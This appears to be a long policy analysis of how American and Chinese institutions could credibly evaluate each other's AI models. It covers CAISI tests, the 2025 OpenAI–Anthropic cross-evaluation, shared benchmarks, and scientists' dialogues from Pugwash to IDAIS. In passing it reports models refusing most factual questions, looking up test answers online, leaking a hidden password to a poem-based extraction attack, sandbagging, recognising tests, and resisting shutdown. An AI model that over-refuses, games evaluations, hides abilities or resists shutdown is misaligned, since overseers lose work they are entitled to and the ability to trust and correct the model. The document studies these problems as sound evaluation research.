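CAISI does not claim to be neutral. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the centre under its new name, tasks it with assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. American politicians may respond to improving Chinese models as the House committees did in their November 2026 report. The committees found that near-frontier performance was helping Chinese models spread through the American economy, and their first group of recommendations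 was to build an American alternative.

A direct reply to CAISI from DeepSeek or the Chinese government is hard to find. But in September 2026, the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 published a translation of a similar report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That report proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The magazine's editors called it a product of "confrontational" thinking and said such threats ultimately served to lobby for action against China.

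Yet in their headline, the editors called the report a "rare admission" by American hawks that they were losing ground. The editors rejected the hawks' motives but treated their praise of Chinese models as news because hawks had little reason to give it.

The main argument for tests by a hostile examiner is that its praise is more convincing than a neutral examiner's, although its criticism is much less so. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that a Chinese model resists hijacking, and a hostile examiner reports resistance in 40% of models that do resist and 5% of models that do not. A favourable report should raise the reader's confidence to 89%, while an unfavourable one should lower it only to 39%. A neutral examiner who is right 80% of the time would move the reader to 80% or 20%.

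The argument applies only to findings that go against the examiner's interests. When CAISI calls a Chinese model very good at cyberattacks, the finding, though complimentary, supports the case for restricting the model. Its findings that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American competitor and that GLM-5.2 withstood public hijacking attacks are better examples, since neither helps sell American models.

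CAISI has also published evidence against American models. When it looked for cheating on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, it found that GPT-5 had solved a task by looking up the solution online in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. It found no such cases for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. A Chinese reader could reasonably find CAISI somewhat more credible for reporting this, but would still have to take its PortBench results on trust. CAISI keeps those tasks private to prevent developers from training on them, so nobody in China can repeat the test.

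## Joint evaluations and shared benchmarks

In a joint evaluation, both sides would know in advance what they were measuring and could check each other's work, unlike in CAISI's private tests. There is no public record of a US frontier developer running one with a Chinese frontier developer. The nearest precedents are an exchange between two American companies, a series of tests by government institutes outside China, and an industry benchmark with a Chinese-language version.

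### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It sent its questions through Anthropic's public API, the connection that customers' programs use to reach a model. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run, which let each tester see more than an ordinary customer could.

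In one of OpenAI's tests, the tester put a password in the model's hidden instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it, for instance by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the easier version. The Claude models also did very well on a harder one. In one failure, Opus 4 identified the attack in its written reasoning but revealed the password anyway.

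Claude did worse on other tests. It was easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, it refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and its accuracy was low when it did answer. The two OpenAI models refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming (deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal), o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

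Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations where they could help with misuse, flatter users, commit sabotage or try to avoid being shut down. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse. However, VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* lists o4-mini among the models that resisted jailbreaks. Both descriptions can be right, because a model may resist jailbreaks and still comply with a harmful request made directly.

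OpenAI seems to have learned little new from the exercise. The company said that Anthropic's results on o3 matched its own and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. It considered some of the scenarios more novel, such as those about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". A company has an obvious reason to say it already knew about its faults, but a rival might still value the confirmation.

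OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak scenario. Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI corrected for them. Without that correction, the report would have made a competitor's model look worse than it was.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a fair ranking, since each company knew its own models much better. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had found by searching for ways to make particular OpenAI models disobey their instructions. Claude did very well, which OpenAI said was expected because the attacks targeted its own models. Claude might have had other weaknesses that nobody had searched for. Similarly, American testers could make a Chinese model look safer than it is by replaying attacks developed on American models.

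The companies' relations were poor even while they cooperated. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic objected to OpenAI's technical staff using its coding tool, because its terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model* quotes OpenAI's reply that evaluating other companies' systems is "industry standard". OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and checking Claude's answers to prompts about subjects such as self-harm. A developer that receives such prompts through an API can't easily tell whether the results will go to the other company's safety team or its product team.

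### The agreement that failed in 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement. A short summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

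The companies dropped the plan, and the reason is not public. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, Ehsan (2026) suggests two possible obstacles. A tester could use the model's answers for distillation, or a company could face heavy legal liability if it released a model after a rival had warned in writing that it was dangerous. The legal risk seems more likely to have mattered, because the proposed terms covered only models that customers could already query, and the promise to delete data would have given some protection against distillation.

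Liability would also have made the tests more convincing to outsiders. A company that expects its model to fail has more to lose from a written warning that a court might later read, so agreeing to the tests would have been a costly signal of the kind the CSET brief describes. But the same legal risk gives a careful company's lawyers a reason to advise against signing. Ehsan argues that only a rule binding every developer would solve this, because a company that stays out of a voluntary scheme avoids the written warnings.

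Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. A Chinese developer might find some of the body's standards useful but would have no more reason to trust a certificate from three American competitors than one from CAISI.

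### Tests by the network of AI safety institutes

Government institutes have done more than companies to run the same tests in several countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 without China. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the network's pilot exercise, several institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, abilities in different languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network used two members' testing software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Even with a single model and shared tools, small differences in how the institutes ran the tests could change the scores.

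Singapore led a larger exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers. The safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied between languages.

Disagreement between graders matters most when unsafe answers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 20 unsafe answers out of 1,000, and an automatic grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the safe answers. The grader will flag about 18 unsafe answers and 29 safe ones, so the measured rate will be 4.7% instead of 2%. A second model that gives 40 unsafe answers will score 6.5%, so it will appear only about 1.4 times as unsafe as the first when it is twice as unsafe. A grader that wrongly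 flags more safe answers in Chinese than in English could also make a model look less safe in Chinese when it behaves the same in both.

Because China is not in the network, Chinese institutes have no say in which subjects it tests or how reviewers should judge an answer in Mandarin. They can still download the same models and use the same software, since both Inspect and Moonshot are open-source. A Chinese institute could therefore repeat much of the work and publish its own results without joining.

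### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI chips, launched AILuminate in December 2024 as a common safety benchmark for chat models. Version 1.0 tests how models respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and advice about weapons. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts in English, releasing half for practice and keeping the rest secret for official grading.

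A model receives one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades depend on how often it gives an unacceptable answer compared with a set of reference models, so the standard for "good" would become stricter if MLCommons chose safer reference models. The top grade has a fixed threshold of less than one unacceptable answer in 1,000. A perfect model would miss that grade if the automatic grader wrongly flagged even two safe answers in 1,000.

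MLCommons added French to its AILuminate benchmark in 2025 and worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a trial version in Chinese. A benchmark in English and Chinese could give American and Chinese developers a common score without either having to admit the other's staff. But a Chinese developer might reasonably want someone other than MLCommons to hold the secret prompts, since it is based in the United States and has many American technology companies as members. AILuminate also covers only general hazard categories, so it is a poor substitute for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

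### What makes a shared score believable

Secret questions protect a benchmark against contamination, and comparing them with public ones can show how much contamination there is. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems honestly, but a quarter of the public problems were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 70% on the public set and 60% on an equally difficult secret set. If both sides know the two scores, they can estimate the leaked share:

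leaked share = (public score − secret score) / (100% − secret score) = 10 / 40 = 25%

This works only if the two sets are equally hard and each side believes that the other did not choose the secret questions after seeing the results. The custodian can meet the second condition by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. When the custodian later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they are the originals.

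Both sides also have to agree on test settings. The choice of prompt affected GLM-5.2's scores in CAISI's tests, and in one OpenAI jailbreak scenario Claude did better with its reasoning disabled. Two honest testers who choose different settings can reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer. The two sides should therefore fix the wording of the instructions, the amount of reasoning, the tools available and the number of attempts before either sees a score.

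A hash can also show that two laboratories tested the same open-weight model. It is much less useful for a closed model, because an outsider cannot tell which weights produce an API's answers. The developer could publish a hash of its weights, but someone with access to its servers would have to confirm that customers were using those weights. A tester without such access can repeat some questions after the official test and look for changes. This might catch a substitution that affects many answers, but not a model that differs from the tested one only in rare situations.

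Repeated runs are necessary because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If each answer has a 5% chance of being unsafe, two laboratories that each put 100 prompts to the same model could differ by about six percentage points by chance. That figure falls to about 1.9 points with 1,000 prompts each, and to about 0.9 with five runs of those 1,000 prompts. If the gap is larger, both laboratories should check their settings and graders before either accuses the other of cheating.

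Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently whenever it is tested. A model might deliberately underperform because its developer trained it to hide an ability, or because it has learned that a high score on a dangerous task leads to restrictions. It might also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In a mild example from OpenAI's exercise, Sonnet 4 treated the hidden instructions as possible role-play or manipulation in its written reasoning. It resisted the attack but also failed to follow the instructions it was supposed to obey.

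Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Every lab will measure a rate of about 2%, and their agreement will make the wrong figure look more reliable. American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields had the same problem when a formula based on Nevada tests exaggerated every Soviet explosion.

Testers can use realistic tasks to make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, and they can look for signs of this recognition in its reasoning or internal activity. With open weights, they can also train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears. None of these checks is conclusive. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes continuing doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of the evaluators, so American and Chinese laboratories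 would be trying to share methods that are still unsettled in both countries.

### What sharing gives away

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate and consider the risks of each:

| Area | Examples | Main risks | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Confirming how much computing power a developer used, or what data it trained on | Inspectors may learn about chips or security systems, and a partner may add a back door that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws |
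| Protocols | Safety frameworks, definitions of an AI incident, security standards for weights | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computing clusters | A partner may use the computers for harmful work or tamper with the system | Share general testing software first |
| Evaluations | Benchmarks, joint attempts to break safeguards | Methods may help a rival improve its models, and questions may reveal national secrets | Choose less sensitive topics, such as false or biased answers |

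They consider infrastructure and evaluations the harder areas for cooperation but do not advise against trying them. Their main concern about evaluations is elicitation, the techniques a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. If an American laboratory shared a better technique to make a joint test accurate, its Chinese partner could build it directly into its own models. A difficult benchmark can also give developers a target, even if it contains no new method.

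Verification research is less likely to advance a rival's models because it usually confirms claims that one side has already made. The Open Skies Treaty followed a similar principle by letting countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. But many of the tools are immature. Bucknall and colleagues consider mathematical proofs of software behaviour inadequate for language models. A partner might also learn a good deal about a data centre while helping to design inspections for it.

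Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little private information, which also limits how much they can prove. A shared US–Chinese definition of an AI incident would help the two countries compare reports, but it wouldn't show that either was reporting honestly. Evaluations can provide evidence of whether claims about released models are honest, though the most informative evaluations tend to be the most sensitive. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies to safety research as well as to inspections.

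RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could also help train that ability. R1's training method needs only a large supply of problems that a computer can mark. A cyber evaluation may provide these, for instance as a set of vulnerable programs and a script that confirms whether the model has broken into each one. A developer could run the model on them thousands of times and reinforce the successful attempts.

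The warning applies most to large private collections of realistic tasks. Sharing a few questions from a public benchmark such as ExploitBench, on which Z.ai has already published scores, would reveal very little.

RAND also worries that safety methods may encourage riskier use. China might, for example, put more dependable models into military systems when they were still not dependable enough. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress sped up. It recommends largely non-technical subjects, such as risk-management procedures, red lines and incident reporting. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force when it was writing required some form of it.

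### How a first US–Chinese test could work

A first test could measure something harmless and easy to define. OpenAI's password test is a good candidate because it requires no knowledge of weapons, works in any language and has a fairly objective result. It would need hard versions of the questions, since three of the models in the 2025 exercise got perfect scores on the easier set. It could proceed as follows:

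1. An American and a Chinese institution choose one open-weight model from each country, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model. They record hashes of both sets of weights before anyone writes a question. The models cannot then have trained on the questions, and neither developer has to open an API to its rival.
2. They ask a neutral host to hold the questions and results. Singapore has suitable software and experience with tests in Mandarin. It also belongs to the network that China is outside, so the Chinese side might want its own observer there, or a different host. Britain's measurement of T-3 convinced Princeton because American physicists trusted the people who made it.
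3. Each side writes half of the questions in its own language and checks the other's translations. They agree on what counts as revealing the password, including whether a poem that spells it out counts. They also fix the settings, the number of runs and the largest difference they would expect from chance. The host publishes a hash of the complete plan.
4. Both sides and the host run all the questions on both models, five times each, using their own computers. They send their results to the host, which releases all three sets at the same moment so that nobody can adjust a figure after seeing another's.
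5. If the results differ by more than the agreed amount, the three teams exchange the models' answers and look for the cause. They also compare the scores on the American and Chinese halves of the questions, in case each side has written questions that suit its own country's model.
6. They publish one paper with the questions, the answers and any disagreement that remains. Neither side can block publication once the runs have begun.

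Bucknall and colleagues would probably call most of this "coordination", which they define as pursuing a common goal independently and in parallel. They warn that closer joint testing could give either side privileged access to the other's computers, a danger that coordination avoids.

The result would be better evidence about the testers than about the models. If the American and Chinese teams got the same scores, each would have more reason to trust the other's tests of models it could not easily examine itself. In 1959, the American and Soviet delegations were still arguing about which seismic readings to count after they had seen the data. Agreeing on the method beforehand would at least make such a dispute harder.

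A second round could include a closed American model. Its developer could give the host API access with the outer filters off, on terms like those OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026, with a promise to delete the answers. The host would then have to prevent leaks to both the Chinese side and the developer, which could see the secret questions as they arrived. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure testing environments that keep such questions private.

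### Possible Chinese counterparts

In January 2025, RAND noted that China had no official national body comparable to the American AI safety institute, though several Chinese institutions were doing similar work. The following month, a group of them presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

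The association would be useful for arranging a test because contacting it once could reach several institutions. But it is a coalition with no laboratory of its own, so a member would have to run the test. Shanghai AI Lab has the most relevant experience, having already tested both American and Chinese models. CAICT has closer links to the companies, as it released the voluntary safety commitments that leading Chinese developers signed in 2024. Concordia AI could also help design the test, since it monitors models from both countries and publishes in English.

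Choosing an American partner is harder. CAISI has the skills, but its openly adversarial role would make it an awkward partner. University researchers have more history of working with Chinese colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues find that from 2017 China was the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. RAND thinks such contact can matter later, because previous exchanges between specialists helped the United States share nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union, while the lack of them hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan.

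## Scientists' dialogues and joint statements, from Pugwash to the AI safety meetings

American and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to agree on a joint test unless some of their researchers already know each other. Scientists from rival countries often meet at unofficial conferences, some of which end in a joint statement. A statement is the easiest kind of shared publication to produce, because nobody has to open a laboratory or run a model. Its effects are hard to trace, and historians still argue about how much the best-known series, the Pugwash conferences, changed Soviet policy.

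### Pugwash and missile defence

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada. Seven were American, and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, came from China. They attended as individuals, so their statements did not commit their governments.

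Any influence the meetings had came after participants returned home. Some participants advised their governments and could repeat a foreign colleague's argument to officials who would have ignored it from a foreign diplomat. The head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, had to justify its work to keep state support, which gave him a reason to report what he had heard. Artsimovich and Pease, who arranged the British visit to T-3, both took part in Pugwash at some point, though that does not show that Pugwash played a part in the invitation.

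The missile defence debate is the example historians have traced most closely. In the early 1960s Soviet leaders thought missile defence was obviously good. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race.

Suppose a country deters attack by making sure 100 of its warheads could always get through. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 200. If it merely fears the defence might stop three-quarters, it will build 400, even if the defence hardly works. Both sides then spend more without becoming safer.

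The Soviet participants were not persuaded at first, and the two sides kept arguing at later meetings and in a smaller US–Soviet study group. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defended areas. *Arms Control Physics*, an article in *Physics Today*, credits contacts between American and Soviet scientists with contributing to the treaty.

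The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the broadest case for such networks in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argued that they changed Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. In his view, the centralised Soviet system helped them because, although very few people could get a new idea to the top, an idea met little resistance once a leader had adopted it. The NRDC's seismic stations fit this pattern, since the Soviet leadership backed them soon after the scientists had agreed on them. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) also treats Pugwash as a political actor in its own right.

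Scientists may have succeeded only when leaders were already willing. Kosygin had dismissed the argument against missile defence when the American defence secretary made it to him. By 1972 the Soviet system around Moscow had run into technical trouble and the United States had begun building its own, so Soviet leaders had other reasons to want limits. The scientists' influence may help explain why Soviet negotiators proposed such extensive limits on missile defence, but ordinary bargaining could have produced a similar treaty without them. Gorbachev later acknowledged that Pugwash had influenced him, but he may already have wanted to disarm and welcomed experts who agreed.

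There may never be enough evidence to settle how much Pugwash mattered. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of its conferences and its complex structure among the difficulties historians face. Kubbig (1998) used records that nobody had examined systematically and found that Pugwash was important as a place to communicate but had clear limitations.

Critics also called Pugwash a Soviet front. In 1980 the US House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates were using the conferences for propaganda. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who co-founded them, conceded in 1998 that a few Soviet participants had obviously come "to push the party line", but said that most were genuine scientists. A delegate with close ties to the state was a poor guide to what Soviet scientists privately thought, but was well placed to carry an American argument back to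 Moscow.

### Four statements on AI safety

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum organises. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, presents the dialogues as a successor to Pugwash. (Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted one of them.) The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists who signed the statement from each:

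| Meeting | Signatories | Staff of large-model companies among them | Main proposal for checking developers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | 19 | None | Independent audits of frontier developers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Zhipu's chief executive, ByteDance's head of research | Government registration of large training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Zhipu's chief scientist, an Anthropic researcher | Research on ways for states to verify each other's claims |
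| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | The same Anthropic researcher, a co-founder of StepFun | "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate verification |

In Beijing the scientists agreed on the red lines. They wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators without human direction, and of systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Each red line needs a test before anyone can enforce it. Whether Kimi K3 has crossed the line on cyberattacks, for example, depends on how realistic the test must be and how much damage counts, and American and Chinese evaluators have not agreed on either.

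The Venice signatories went furthest on verification. They proposed early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. Independent auditors would get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. The signatories also called for research on methods that would let states "credibly check an AI developer's evaluation results" and eventually check one another's declarations of large training runs. They named audits, software records and special features in AI chips as possible tools. They also asked for safety and verification funds that would grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

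Many of the hardware tools were still unbuilt or untested a year later. The proposal would also give a rival only indirect access to the evidence, because each developer would present its safety case to its own government. Chinese officials would learn how safe an American model was only if they trusted the American authorities, or if the two governments agreed to recognise each other's procedures. The signatories asked for such recognition. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is mainly a request to governments.

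The Shanghai meeting was about deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, and cited case studies as support. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but a public statement from such a meeting is hard to find.

No signatory on the four lists named OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek as an employer. The company staff who did sign differed in their power to act on what they had signed. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, could have ordered his company to test for every red line, while Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, could only have recommended that his company do so.

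The dialogues have also had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives. During the Shanghai meeting, the city's Communist Party secretary received Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). None of the four meetings took place in the United States, and IDAIS describes no comparable session with officials in Washington.

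### Research agendas and reviews written together

American companies were better represented in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025 to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. A committee of eight, including Bengio and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, had circulated a draft, which the writers revised several times after comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Chinese universities and research institutes took part, but no large Chinese AI company did.

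That changed at the second meeting, in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group alongside people from the same four American companies. DeepSeek and Zhipu were still missing, and so was every US federal agency. All the contributors took part as individuals.

Some statements in the document are awkward for the contributors' employers, although it reports no new tests of any model. Casper and Mindermann describe the auditing of AI systems as immature and warn that some results are less trustworthy because models can recognise tests. They also write that safeguards on open-weight models are relatively easy to remove. Alibaba and Meta have both released such models, so their employees had less reason than most to endorse that point. Their endorsement is therefore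 better evidence of real agreement than a general call for safe AI would be.

Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by sharing what they know. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. For AI they suggest verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, citing Bucknall and colleagues, who were more cautious about evaluations. The 2026 edition also recommends research on hardware that would let a company or state prove it was honouring a commitment without exposing its secrets. Such hardware would be comparable to the missile sensor in the INF Treaty, and experts from both countries agree that it should be invented.

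The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a joint review of existing evidence. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, which the United States and China both attended, asked for the series it belongs to. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain that 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and that the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. Bengio, as chair, is ultimately responsible for the text.

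A single person with the final say can keep in a finding that some government dislikes. The Singapore writers were looking for points of broad agreement, so they had more reason to leave out what divided them. But any review is limited by the evidence available. If a developer has never published the results of a test for biological risks, Bengio's panel cannot report them, no matter how many countries nominate its members.

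### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Scientists who attend international meetings may not share their governments' concerns. For this reason, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, left out international declarations and examined what governments and companies had written for domestic audiences.

In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read each one line by line in its original language and sorted the relevant passages by risk and by method of governance, which produced 241 Chinese quotations and 189 American ones. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed where their judgments differed. They rated overlap "strong" if most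 or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of it diverged.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, lack of robustness, bias, unexplainable systems | External audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
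| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, limits on inputs, liability, pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on subjects that hardly anyone would dispute. It is moderate on dangerous capabilities and model evaluations, which matter more to a rival, and weakest on disclosure of information. Hazardous chemicals are an example of moderate agreement. CAICT, the Chinese research institute, tested models for them under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. The American documents were more concerned with how much AI would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A Chinese and an American lab could therefore both truthfully report that they had tested for chemical risks, even though they had measured quite different things.

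Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that such sorting involves interpretation, and they did not calculate how often their coders agreed. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum and signed two of the IDAIS statements, so he had some incentive to find promising topics. A bigger problem is that the documents are out of date. About 85% of the American quotations came from nine executive-branch documents, and President Trump has since rescinded the most important of these, Biden's 2023 order on AI. In 2025 Vice President Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Chinese standards, by contrast, were moving towards covering the dangers that American labs had been testing for.

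### Looking for effects

A joint statement is fairly good evidence that its signatories understand a danger in similar terms, but much weaker evidence of what their employers will do. Zhipu's chief executive signed a statement in Beijing and its chief scientist signed one in Venice, but when Stelling and colleagues checked in 2025, the company had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

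Statements signed by researchers at American companies do not bind those companies either. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitments to pause development, after one of its researchers had signed two statements calling for strict safety assurance.

The framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI is the best candidate for a real effect of the joint statements. Its red and yellow lines closely resemble the red lines and early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement, which came first. Two Shanghai AI Lab scientists also signed the Venice statement, and Concordia's founder signed the Shanghai one.

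But the Venice signatories wrote that their approach built on existing company policies, and Anthropic had published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before any of the dialogues. Chinese researchers could have taken the idea from that document. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Tencent had already discussed American model evaluations in a white paper. If the framework also drew on published American work, the idea spread through ordinary publication, and the dialogues may only have made it more respectable.

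Official Chinese texts are even harder to interpret. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them, but its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants an international agreement on advanced AI and so looked for encouraging statements. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models and called for vigilance about self-improvement. Deception and self-improvement had both been on the Beijing list two and a half years earlier. However, TC260 also discussed industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests, so its experts may have drawn on the research rather than the Beijing list.

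Chinese officials were also worried about losing control of AI before the dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping was restating an established Chinese position when he called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control".

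The clearest link to policymakers is through people. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao have all signed IDAIS statements, and all three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. They can take an argument from a meeting to those who write policy, as some Pugwash scientists did. But they were already prominent, which is partly why the organisers would want them there. Beijing also has other advisers. One of them, Zheng Nanning, is on none of the four lists of signatories. Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* reports that he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned in July about losing control of self-improving AI.

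Historians would need drafts, minutes or the recollections of the officials involved to tell influence from coincidence. They have some such records for the ABM Treaty, but have not fully settled the question.

### The case for discounting the statements

Sceptics point out that organisers choose who attends. If a country had 1,000 AI researchers and only one in 20 worried about losing control of AI, those 50 would still be more than enough to fill a conference and sign a unanimous statement. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says that warnings of an AI catastrophe feel remote and Western to many people in China. It suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down and detaining whoever was responsible.

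The signatories are clearly unrepresentative of researchers, but that matters less for influencing policy than for measuring opinion. A government is more likely to listen to Yao, who won computing's highest prize, than to an average researcher. Alibaba and Huawei staff also attended the Singapore meeting, which suggests that interest in AI safety extends beyond a small circle of academics.

State control is a more serious objection. Fu Ying, who signed three of the statements, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and two officials of CAICT, which is under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. An American reader cannot easily tell whether such people sign out of conviction, with permission or on instructions. In one respect this makes their signatures more useful, because they indicate what the Chinese state will tolerate, which may matter more to a rival government than a scientist's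 private opinion. But Beijing gives up very little by letting its experts sign, and could do so just as readily if it planned to ignore every red line.

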